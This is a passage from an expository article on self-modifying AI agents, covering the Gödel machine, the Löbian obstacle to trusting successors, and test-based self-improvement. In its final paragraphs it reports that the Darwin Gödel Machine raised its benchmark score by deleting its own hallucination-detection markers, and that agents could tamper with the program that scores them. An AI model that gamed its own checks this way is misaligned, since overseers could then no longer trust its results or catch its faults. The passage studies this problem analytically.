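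An agent that protects its code is not necessarily doing what its designers built it to do. The reinforcement-learning agent, for example, protects its code in order to keep deceiving itself. Protecting code can also prevent an agent from learning. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes a survival-seeking agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never tries the action again, so it would not find out if the action later became safe.

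### Rewriting only on proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is a design for an agent that rewrites itself deliberately and safely. It starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial software (including the proof searcher), its utility function and what its designers know about the environment. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now would give a higher expected utility than continuing with the old one, which might find an even better rewrite later. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine switches.

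The machine can rewrite any part of its software, including the proof searcher and the utility function. Hibbard quotes Schmidhuber's conclusion that it would change its utility function only after proving that the change was useful according to the current one, so it is realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense. It can also value an upgrade that their ideal agent would regard as pointless. Because its axioms describe the hardware it runs on, it could prove that a new routine produces the same answers in half the time and that the time saved is worth having.

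The Gödel machine's proofs are only as reliable as its axioms. Hibbard objects that the machine's description of itself leaves out the possibilities that the environment will damage its computer or program and that its resources will increase. A proof that a new program is better on a working processor may be worthless if the new program overheats the processor. Ring and Orseau add that nothing would prevent the machine from using a delusion box. If its utility is just the reward it receives, using the box does increase its utility.

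### Trusting a successor

Even an agent with correct axioms and unlimited time has difficulty proving that it can trust a successor like itself. Suppose a robot takes an action only if its formal theory T proves that the action is safe. The robot is considering a new program that follows the same rule but runs twice as fast. It can't check every action the new program will take, because the faster program is useful precisely for finding proofs the robot hasn't found. So the robot needs a proof that whatever T proves to be safe really is safe.

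Löb's theorem, which also causes the trouble in the five-and-ten problem, rules this out. The robot could guarantee only those actions that T already proves safe, one at a time. It couldn't guarantee the successor's reasoning in general, even though the successor reasons exactly as the robot does. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, applies even to an agent that makes no changes, because the program it will run tomorrow is also a successor it has to trust.

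Designers can't solve the problem by adding an axiom that T, including the new axiom, is always right. By Löb's theorem, the enlarged theory could prove anything, including that a disastrous rewrite is safe. Fallenstein and Soares describe a choice between a system that is too powerful, which becomes inconsistent and may approve obviously bad rewrites, and one that is too weak to approve obviously good ones.

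One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a slightly weaker theory. Let T₁ be T₀ with an added axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉, which can trust one that uses T₈. After ten rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied sequences of agents that build their own successors and looked for ways to avoid this loss of strength.

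In the 2014 paper, Hibbard argues that agents should reason only about finite sets, because current physics implies that the universe can hold no more than about 10¹²⁰ bits of information. A logical theory of finite sets can be both consistent and complete. Löb's theorem concerns theories that can express ordinary arithmetic, with its infinitely many numbers, so it doesn't apply in the same way. But a practical obstacle remains, because a statement about a finite world can still be far too hard to check. A robot that had to go through every possible state of even a small computer would never finish.

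The remaining option is to give up certainty. An agent that uses logical induction can learn from experience that its later estimates tend to be better than its present ones. It can then trust a future version of itself without proving that this version is always right. Hibbard similarly recommends estimating and minimising the probability that a system will fail, instead of proving that it can't. These methods avoid the Löbian obstacle because they don't require a guarantee, but they allow the small errors that can add up in Tětek and colleagues' model.

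### Testing instead of proving

Practical self-improving systems test their changes. *Darwin Godel Machine*, a course page about one such system, describes the proof that Schmidhuber required as impossible in practice. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is an agent that proposes edits to its own Python code. It keeps an archive of its versions and scores each new one on programming problems, such as those in SWE-bench, which are real faults in software projects. By keeping the edits that improved its results, it raised its SWE-bench score from 20% to 50%.

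Testing avoids Hibbard's original difficulty because the agent doesn't have to predict what a better version of itself would do. It can build that version and measure how well it performs. Miles's just-copy-it algorithm used the same idea, trying each change on a copy. An agent that works this way can read and edit its whole program without a theory of why an edit helps.

A test gives much weaker assurance than a proof from correct axioms. If a new version passes 300 randomly chosen tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that it fails on less than about 1% of such problems. The result is weak evidence about problems of a different kind, or about faults that take longer to appear than the test lasts. Small risks also accumulate over many rewrites. If each accepted edit has a 1% chance of containing an undetected serious fault, the chance that at least one of 100 edits contains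 one is 63%.

The agent may also find edits that improve its score without improving its work. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score by removing markers in its own code that were there to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as true. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents could similarly tamper with the program that reports their wins, since a fixed standard offers no protection if an agent can change the evidence being judged. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive makes it possible to restore an earlier version, which Tětek and colleagues' model doesn't allow. But someone first has to notice that the newer version is worse, and in this case it had scored higher.
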